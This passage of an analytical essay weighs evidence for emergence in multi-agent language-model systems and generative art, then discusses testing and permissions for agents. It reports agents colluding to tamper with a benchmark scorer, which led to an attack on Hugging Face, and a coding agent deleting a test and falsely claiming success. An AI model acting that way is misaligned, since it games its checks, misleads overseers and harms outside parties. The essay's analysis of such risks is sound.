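Li, Li and Zhou then tested two ways in which a community might affect its members. They divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and checked whether the next ten were closer to the popular posts than to the unpopular ones. The next ten were no closer to the popular posts, and shuffling the scores at random gave almost the same result. The researchers also compared an agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. The later posts had moved no closer to that post than to a random post published on the same day. The most influential accounts kept changing, so no lasting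 leaders appeared.

This is better evidence about emergence than the origin of a few viral themes, because it tests whether interaction had any effect. It also fits Ning Li's finding that, on average, 91% of the viral material appeared in new posts and only 9% in replies. If a theme had grown through conversation, more of it should have appeared in replies.

However, the tests measured the general meaning of posts, so they could miss other kinds of influence between agents. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that comments often triggered rapid activity by other agents, even when the comments got no direct replies. Agents may therefore have affected when others acted without affecting what they wrote about.

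### What the instructions explain

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook over 40 days and compared them with archived copies of the instructions the site sent to its agents. The site had profiles, votes and communities, but the agents seemed to interact little through them. More than 91% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on sites used by people.

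The archived copies showed six changes to the instructions, and the agents' behaviour often changed with them. Limits on posting took effect at once. Advice to upvote good posts, for example, had no visible effect until the site made it an explicit step in the checklist agents followed at each visit. A redesign of that checklist in March halved daily posts.

Other things on the site were changing at the same time, so these changes were not a controlled experiment. Still, behaviour repeatedly matched the instructions, which makes the instructions a better explanation of Moltbook's overall activity than any process among the agents. This match also suggests why Moltbook agents did not converge as agents in the naming game did. The naming game's prompt told agents that points mattered, whereas Moltbook agents could reward one another with votes but did not act as if votes mattered.

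### Simulated towns and working groups

Moltbook had a much smaller predecessor in Generative Agents, a 2023 project in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 language agents in a simulated town. Each agent had a personality, a memory and a daily routine. The agents formed relationships, passed on news and coordinated plans. In the best-known event, the researchers gave one agent the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and agents spread the invitations and turned up.

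The party therefore began with an instruction, but the agents organised it. Their organising was a real group result, since no agent's description contained the guest list. But the models had learned from a lot of text about how people arrange parties, and Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that such simulations are designed to bring out social behaviour.

The company Emergence AI built a longer-running environment called Emergence World in 2026. According to Passaro and colleagues, groups of dozens of agents there cooperated to create and maintain shared institutions. Institutions are harder to achieve than a shared name, because agents have to keep following them even when it would be easier not to. Whether they are emergent depends on how much of them the environment supplied. If it offered the agents a town hall and a voting procedure, a council would not be very surprising. It would be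 more informative to run the same model repeatedly and see whether the runs produce different institutions.

Agents in another simulation that Anagnou and Salge describe had a less explicit goal. They were told that they would die if their energy fell below zero, but not that they should survive or reproduce. They still reproduced, and they often abandoned tasks that required crossing a deadly area. When food was very scarce, agents using the strongest models attacked one another. Anagnou and Salge attribute this to the way people write about death. If they are right, much of the behaviour came from each agent's training, and the shared environment created the situations in which it appeared.

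Groups of agents have also coordinated during ordinary technical work. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while working on a benchmark. Passaro and colleagues recount that the agents organised joint projects to tamper with the benchmark's scorer, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Single agents also tamper with scorers, but the group may have added scale and a division of labour. Running the same agents without a way to exchange messages would show how much difference working as a group made.

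### Grading the cases

The cases differ most in how well anyone can rule out the other explanations:

| Case | What people specified | What happened | Rival explanation that remains | Evidence for group-level emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game, small groups | Pairs, points and memory | Groups agreed, on different names in different runs | Training may supply the strategy, but not the winning name | Strong |
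| Naming game, large groups | The same | Groups that agreed always chose the same word | Each agent's responses, multiplied by size | Moderate, because equations can predict it |
| Fixed partners | The same, plus the network | Some groups agreed only with lasting partners | The result may be specific to simulated agents | Strong, within the simulation |
| Moltbook's viral themes | Personalities and suggested topics | Religion, manifestos and talk of consciousness | Human prompting and shared training | Weak |
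| Moltbook as a society | Checklists and posting limits | Heavy activity with little mutual influence | Instructions explain most of it | Weak |
| Generative Agents | Personalities, memories and the wish for a party | Agents spread invitations and attended | Knowledge of how people hold parties | Moderate |
| Emergence World | A shared environment | Agents maintained institutions | The environment may have suggested them | Undecided |
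| OpenAI's working agents | A benchmark and a way to exchange files | Joint tampering with the scorer | Habits that single agents already have | Moderate for the coordination, weak for the aim |

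## How artists and engineers decide which surprises to accept

OpenAI gave its agents a benchmark to work on and did not want them to attack another company, but many artists build systems hoping for something unplanned. Both have to decide how much to leave to the system, who checks the results, and what to do with unexpected ones.

### AARON and Generative Art I

The painter Harold Cohen spent more than three decades on AARON, a program that draws and paints. The critic Mitchell Whitelaw describes AARON as Cohen's attempt to move his own knowledge of painting into a formal system (*Metacreation*, 2004).

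AARON, which Cohen began in 1973, consists of rules that each pair a condition with an action. Nake gives the example of a rule that turns the drawing tool left or right if there is a figure ahead. The program also needs exact definitions of "figure", "ahead" and "turn". If several rules apply at once, a system of this kind may use the first on its list or choose among them. AARON's early drawings were abstract black-and-white shapes, while later ones reminded viewers of rocks, birds, plants and people. By the end, AARON had so many rules that Cohen, who had written them all, was no longer sure he understood how they depended on one another.

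Cohen never got AARON to choose among its own drawings. In a 2007 essay, he regretted that it could not tell him which ones to print, or see the implications of what it did well and move on to new art. He doubted that these were absolute limits on computers and put them on his "can't-do-that list", from which he had already had to remove other items.

An earlier paper by Cohen explains why choosing matters. After studying his young daughter's drawings, he concluded that in creative work the artist must notice something in the picture that nobody consciously put there and be prepared to act on it, perhaps by changing direction. On this account, a surprise contributes to creative work only when somebody acts on it, and with AARON that person was always Cohen.

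Nake places a program of his own at the opposite end of the spectrum. He wrote Generative Art I, which he also calls Generative Aesthetics I, in Toronto in 1968–69. It contains no knowledge of how anyone draws. The user states conditions that the finished picture must meet, and the program looks for a picture that meets them:

1. For each colour, the user may set a permitted range for its surprise, in Helmar Frank's sense of surprisal divided by the average surprisal, and for a related measure of how conspicuous it is.
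2. The user may also ask for the highest or lowest possible score on a formula for aesthetic value. (Asking for the lowest was an option for people who distrusted the formula.)
3. The program works out what share of the picture each colour should have.
4. It divides the picture into quarters and distributes the colours among them so that the overall shares stay the same.
5. It divides each quarter in the same way, and stops when a square has only one colour or reaches a minimum size.

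Suppose a picture has two colours and the user wants the rarer one to have a surprise between 2 and 3. The rarer colour must cover between about 21% and 30% of the picture. If the program uses 25%, it might fill 60%, 40%, 0% and 0% of the four quarters with that colour. The last two quarters are finished, and the program divides the other two again.

Nake's user could therefore specify in advance how much surprise a picture should have. But this measure of surprise depends only on how much of the picture each colour covers, so a picture can meet the requirement without surprising anyone.

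The program printed symbols that stood for colours. Nake and a group of young artists made only two of the printouts into pictures, by gluing small pieces of coloured cardboard to panels 128 centimetres square. He concluded at the time that this kind of formal aesthetics did not work. He later became less sure, because he had run too few experiments and had not designed them systematically. His later judgement seems fairer, since two finished pictures are too few to test the approach.

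### Selection by taste, by measurement or by nobody

In *E-volved Cultures* (2005), by the Dutch artists Erwin Driessens and Maria Verstappen, eight invisible agents, each the size of one pixel, wander over a grid of coloured cells. Each agent reads the colours around it, then chooses a new colour for its cell and a direction to move in. The agents work much like Langton's ant, but with many colours, and each has its own rules. The artists wrote neither drawing rules nor conditions for the finished picture.

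In *E-volver*, software randomly generates the rules that groups of agents follow to make pictures, then breeds those rules. People look at the pictures, and the rules behind the ones they like become more common in later generations. According to Rhizome's page on *E-volver*, the machine cannot evaluate the pictures' aesthetic qualities, and people can barely understand its inner workings. People therefore control the outcome only by reacting to the pictures.

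In *Living with E-volved Cultures*, Whitelaw (2006) explains that visitors steer the evolution in the gallery installation, while the artists picked the groups of agents that run in the screensaver. He had run the screensaver for a month or two without tiring of it. One group's picture looked to him like satellite footage of a rainforest, with rivers that silted up and found new channels.

The artists had removed human taste from the breeding in an earlier work, *Breed* (1995–2000). *Morphogenetics* (Whitelaw, 2003) describes how it makes a sculpture. The program divides a solid cube into eight smaller cubes and leaves some of them empty. It then divides the smaller cubes, each according to its neighbours, and after five rounds the form is 32 cubes wide. The program scores the form on its volume, its surface area and how well its parts connect. It then makes small random changes to the rules,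 keeping those that raise the score, until no small change helps.

Engineers usually dislike this kind of search because it can get stuck on a mediocre solution. It suited Driessens and Verstappen because searches that get stuck in different places produce different sculptures under the same criteria. They said they wanted to avoid both the influence of taste and "complete unpredictability". Taste still influenced the final stage, however, because they selected only some of the forms to build in plywood and other materials.

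Some artists give up even the final selection. *Demystifying Generative Autonomy* (Bauman, 2024) contrasts two ways of publishing a drawing program's output. In short-form work, such as Vera Molnár's, the artist may generate hundreds of pictures and keep the best. In long-form work, a buyer pays first, and the code that identifies the payment on a blockchain sets the picture's variables, so neither the artist nor the buyer has seen the picture before the sale.

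A program has to be much more reliable if the artist doesn't select from its output. Suppose that one picture in 200 is a dud. An artist who selects will discard the duds before anyone sees them. A long-form series of 1,000 will contain about five, and the chance of it having none is less than 1%. To have a 90% chance of a series without duds, the program must fail no more than about once in 9,500 pictures. Artists who stop selecting therefore have to think about failure rates, much as engineers do.

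Driessens and Verstappen's *The Factory* avoids that problem. An automated production line makes wax sculptures, each one different, then documents and destroys them without human intervention. Nobody has to decide which sculptures are good enough to keep, because the line destroys them all. McCormack and colleagues see the work as a parody of an art world that always needs something new to exhibit.

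### Who the author is

McCormack and colleagues distinguish "strong" from "weak" generative art. In strong generative art, the computer has most of the creative independence, and the designer leaves as faint a creative signature as possible. In weak generative art, the computer is more of a tool or assistant, and the human is mainly responsible for the creative work.

The distinction combines how independently the system runs with how visible its designer is in the result, and these can vary separately. AARON seems strong on the first count, since it could complete a drawing without Cohen's help, but weak on the second, since it drew according to Cohen's ideas about drawing. Work by artists who breed images is hard to classify for the same reason. Whitelaw points out that the sculptor William Latham's evolved shapes all have a family resemblance, because the code limits what can evolve. The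 art world accepts that resemblance as Latham's personal style. An artist's style therefore remains visible when a system makes the choices, if the artist designed the range of choices.

Nake denies that AARON was creative in any serious sense. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AARON can do only what its rules allow.
2. Cohen could have added rules that change other rules, and further rules that change those, but there would always be a top level that the program could not alter.
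3. Humans can always go beyond such limits.
4. So AARON has only a "pseudo-creativity", and the creativity belongs to Cohen.

The second step is persuasive for a program like AARON, but the third is mostly an assertion. If a brain follows physical laws that it cannot change, it has a fixed top level too, and Nake does not explain why that matters less for a brain than for a program. He also accepts that nobody could rigorously prove machines can never have interests or purposes of their own.

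Bauman is more willing to share the credit, arguing that artists who give up control also give up some authorship, and that a few systems are close to being co-authors. He suggests that one clue is whether the artist has given the system a human name, though a name seems to be better evidence of the artist's affection than of the system's abilities.

Cohen was inconsistent. He called AARON his "other self", but he also joked that he would be the first artist to have a posthumous exhibition of new work. His son Paul, also an artist, considers his father and AARON inseparable. Another artist would have to develop any new version of AARON, so there would be a third party to credit.

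Much of the dispute over authorship comes from treating it as a single thing. After Cohen's death, someone could run AARON and frame one of its drawings. Cohen would have written the rules, someone else would have selected the drawing, and nobody could say whether Cohen would have printed it. Calling AARON the author would add nothing to that account and would make it harder to see who made which choices. In 2012, McCormack and colleagues thought that the artist was mainly responsible for the aesthetics of what existing systems made, even when a system produced a huge number of images, but they left open whether a machine could one day be an artist. Someone would still need to take responsibility for what a more capable system does.

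### The computational sublime

Some artists want a system to keep surprising them after they know how it works. McCormack and Dorin (2001) called the feeling such works can produce the "computational sublime."

In older theories of art, the sublime is a mixture of fear and delight in front of something overwhelming. Immanuel Kant distinguished between things that overwhelm by their size and things that overwhelm by their power. Edmund Burke thought the delight came from a conflict between feeling threatened and knowing one is safe. In *On Wonder and Betrayal*, Dorin (2003) gives the example of a tiger roaring behind bars.

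The computational version replaces the tiger with calculation. Humans built and programmed the computer, but it works too fast and on too large a scale for any human to follow. On a Game of Life grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells that updates 30 times a second, the program computes 30 million cell states every second. A viewer who looks at one corner knows they are missing everything else, even though they could learn all the rules in a minute.

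Dorin applies the idea to *IMA Traveller*, another work by Driessens and Verstappen. Each pixel keeps splitting into new pixels whose colours depend on their neighbours, so the viewer seems to fall endlessly into the picture. The viewer can steer the fall with the mouse but cannot stop it. Dorin finds this more interesting than the endless fractal zooms popular in the 1980s, because it makes the viewer's relationship with the machine part of the work.

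Dorin thinks a single shock is not enough, and describes an artist who wants software that is a source of "genuine and continuing fascination" even to the person who wrote it. Whitelaw's weeks with the screensaver are a small piece of evidence that this can happen, though he already admired the work. In Dorin's theory, the pleasure also depends on the viewer being safe, which matters outside art. A person whose bank account the software could empty would probably not enjoy being surprised by it.

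### Emergence or the appearance of it

In the abstract of their paper, McCormack and Dorin offer the computational sublime as a way for artists to "suggest" that their work is more than the sum of its parts. A work can suggest this without it being true, which raises the question of whether artists want emergence itself or only the appearance of it.

Whitelaw found that nearly all artists who use artificial life techniques describe their work as emergent, and that the hope for "something extra" drives the whole field. He then compared the works with Cariani's strict definition, which requires a system's behavior to depart from a complete model of the system. None of the works evolved new senses or new categories of perception, and those that used artificial evolution changed only the part of the program that the artist had allowed to change. Whitelaw wants to know what prevents artists from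 getting what they say they want, and he insists that he is not trying to debunk their work.

He answers by supposing that a program like Latham's could evolve new kinds of shape, for example by fetching shapes from the internet. The designer would have to build in the ability to use the internet, so the novelty would be another option the designer had prepared. If the designer prepared nothing and let the code change at random, the program would most likely crash. Artists therefore need more and more technical control to build systems that are meant to escape their control, and at some point they have to give up their intentions.

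A remark by Dorin suggests a more direct test. The rules of the Game of Life do not depend on where the cells appear on the screen. If a programmer scrambled the cells' positions on the screen, the computation would continue and every glider would still exist in the program's memory, but the viewer would see only flickering dots. By most definitions that leave out the observer, the emergence would be unchanged. Hardly anyone would display the scrambled version as art, so emergence alone cannot be what people value.

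A film of the game looks identical to a live run, but no cell in it affects any other. Someone who found out that an *E-volved Cultures* screen was showing a recording would probably feel cheated, even if the picture had not changed. Viewers seem to want to see a pattern and to believe that a process is producing it as they watch.

That belief is easy to exploit. Whitelaw warns that emergence can become "a form of antiexplanation", a vague answer that ends the investigation. Tikka highlights the passage in *Metacreation*, a review of the book. Yudkowsky made much the same complaint three years after Whitelaw. A vague answer may do little harm in a gallery, but it is a bigger problem when an engineer gives one to a customer.

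### Three categories of surprise

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, asked what engineers should do about systems whose behaviour they cannot fully explain. They separate three cases:

- **Unsurprise:** the system does what its designer expected.
- **Unsurprising surprise:** the designer cannot fully explain what the system does, but the surprise stays within well-defined bounds.
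- **Surprising surprise:** the result takes everyone completely aback.

They illustrate unsurprise with an imaginary cart that delivers mail in an office by following lines painted on the floor. The customer has only vague wishes: the cart should visit certain areas, avoid getting stuck and leave room for people. But the engineer understands geometry and has experience with such carts, so a good layout of lines will meet those wishes exactly.

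The pleased customer then orders a robot that clears rubbish from the floor at night. The engineer does not know how to write rules for this and evolves the robot's behaviour instead. In tests, the robot clears 72% of the items it finds. The customer is satisfied. The engineer is amazed by the robot's strange path and cannot explain it in terms of sensors and motors. Ronald and Sipper compare the engineer's situation to planning one's own surprise party.

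The story is invented, so the 72% is not evidence about real robots. The story does show that bounds come from what people count. The engineer knows roughly how much rubbish the robot will leave behind because somebody counted it, but nobody counted how often the robot removed something that was not rubbish. If it threw away a signed contract that had fallen off a desk, the surprise would be outside the tested bounds, even though the 72% was correct.

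Language models have produced both ordinary surprises and surprising ones. Developers expect an agent to word its messages differently from run to run, and they can roughly estimate how much by measuring its consistency. Few people expected that training a model on insecure code would make it talk about enslaving humans. The category depends on what people had written down or measured beforehand, so two teams may classify the same surprise differently.

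Ronald and Sipper also distinguish problems during design from problems in use. A program that evolves ways to pack boxes on a pallet may take an unpredictable time to find a good one, but anyone can see whether the packing works. A program that distributes traffic among web servers may work well for months and then fail badly under an extreme load. They argue that people trust conventional designs because well-understood theories support them and engineers know where those theories stop applying. Emergent designs have no such known limits, so any product that contains one should go through a much stricter review of its testing before release.

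Their contrast is too sharp, because conventional products also surprise people. They themselves mention that anti-lock brakes have failed dangerously after going on sale. Their recommendation still makes sense, because if nobody can explain why a design works, tests are the main evidence that it does. The question is then how much tests can show.

### What 300 runs without a failure can show

Suppose that an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave open at 95% confidence:

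p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could be zero, but it could also be about 1%. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still get through 300 runs without a failure about once in 20 attempts. If a company then used it for 10,000 tasks, it should expect about 100 failures. A quick approximation for the limit is 3 divided by the number of runs:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
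|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many runs. If one of the 300 runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the developer needs 473 runs in total, with no further failures, to get it back below 1%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a developer may reach 300 runs by repeating 30 tasks ten times each. If failure depended only on the task, the repeats would add no information, and the limit would be 9.5%, as for 30 runs. Agents usually vary between attempts, so the limit lies between 9.5% and the figure for 300 independent runs. Correcting an agent until it passes the same 300 tests also weakens the evidence, because the developer has then fitted the agent to the tests.

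The calculation does not cover conditions that the tests left out. Whitelaw reports, for example, that Thompson's evolved circuit did worse on another, supposedly identical chip, and that its behaviour changed when the temperature rose or fell. A million more tests on the first chip at the same temperature would not have revealed either problem. Thompson later varied the conditions during breeding so that the circuits would work over a wider range.

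Even a rare situation can matter if the tests omit it. Suppose that 2% of an agent's real tasks involve such a situation, such as an instruction in an unfamiliar language, and that the agent fails half of them. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1%, however many tests it passes. Repeating the tests reduces uncertainty only about the conditions they cover. Finding the others takes imagination, reports from real use and people who try to make the agent fail.

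### Where the analogy between artworks and agents fails

The history of generative art can seem to support a relaxed attitude towards agents. Artists let systems surprise them and often got better work as a result. Language agents are generative systems too, so perhaps developers should also welcome what they did not plan. The argument works only if agents share the conditions that made surprise acceptable in art. Four of those conditions are easy to check:

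| System | Can someone inspect the result first? | Can someone undo it? | Who bears the cost? | Is surprise the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARON | Yes | Yes, by discarding the drawing | Cohen | Partly |
| Long-form drawing program | No | Not easily after the sale | Buyer and artist | Largely |
| Program that packs pallets | Yes | Yes, by repacking | The company using it | No |
| Coding agent on a real project | Sometimes | Usually, if someone notices | The user | No |
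| OpenAI's 1,200 benchmark agents | Nobody did in time | Probably not completely | Partly Hugging Face | No |

Cohen could inspect a whole drawing before he printed it. A programmer can also read an agent's code before using it, but has to know what to look for. In Zhang's study, a coding agent deleted a test, and the change was visible. But unlike a drawing, the agent's work came with a misleading report, which falsely claimed success and so gave the user a reason not to look.

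Whether to accept a surprise depends partly on how easily its result can be undone. A user can restore a deleted test from an earlier copy of the project, but a payment may be hard to recover. How long a mistake goes unnoticed also matters, because other work may come to depend on it.

People can reasonably accept a risk for themselves that they have no right to accept for others. A failed picture wasted some of Noll's own paper. OpenAI decided to let 1,200 agents exchange files, but Hugging Face, which had no part in that decision, suffered the attack. Artists sometimes pass risk to others too. The buyer of a long-form picture takes on part of the risk, but at least knows that the picture will be a surprise.

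Whether a surprise is welcome depends partly on the system's purpose. Kate Vass Galerie's description of the artist Jared Tarbell, in *CHAPTER III — ORGANISM*, presents even a system's collapse as worth discovering. An office that uses a system to pay invoices would not want it to collapse. But surprise is sometimes the goal outside art too. The mathematicians who received OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's conjecture wanted a result that nobody had foreseen, and they could check it before relying on it.

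The conditions therefore group cases differently from the labels "art" and "engineering". Suppose an artist puts two language agents in a gallery and shows their conversation on a screen. If the agents drift into talk of cosmic bliss, as copies of Claude Opus 4 did, that may improve the exhibition. If the artist also lets the agents send messages from visitors' phones, the work meets hardly any of the conditions, although the models and the artistic purpose are the same.

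Inspection and undoing are matters of degree, and people delegate to other people without checking everything they do, so it would be unreasonable to hold agents to a standard that no employee meets. But an employer can usually question an employee, who also risks losing a reputation and perhaps a job. A company may also run copies of one model in thousands of places, so a single flaw can cause the same failure in many of them at once.

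### Limits on what a surprise can do

A designer who cannot predict what a system will do can still limit the actions available to it. The agents in *E-volved Cultures* can only change a cell's colour and move to another cell, so Driessens and Verstappen did not need to understand the agents' evolved rules to know that the worst possible result was an ugly picture.

Their robot *Tickle* shows that the same approach can work when a system touches people. It is a metal box about the size of a cigarette packet that crawls over a person's body on rubber tracks. Verstappen says that good tickling has to be unpredictable, so the path should surprise the person lying down. The artists left the route open and used sensors only to make the robot turn or reverse before it falls off.

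For language agents, the corresponding limits are permissions. An agent might be allowed to work on a copy of the files, read some information but not change it, or draft a message for a person to send. These limits reduce the harm from surprises nobody has thought of, which a test for known failures cannot do. If an agent has a 1% chance per run of deleting something important, it would make about ten such deletions over 1,000 runs. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten reduces that to about one. An agent without permission to delete causes none, provided that the restriction holds and the agent cannot destroy the same file in another way.

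That proviso matters because some agents have tampered with the tests and scorers meant to constrain them. Asking a person to approve every step also has a weakness, because someone who has approved 200 harmless actions in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Approval probably works best when designers reserve it for actions that are hard to undo or affect other people.

Restricting an agent's permissions can also prevent useful work. An agent that can only read files cannot repair them, and a rule that blocks every unfamiliar method will block good ones. Thompson would never have got his circuit if he had insisted on conventional design. He let evolution produce unconventional designs inside the chip, where a bad circuit would only earn a low score.
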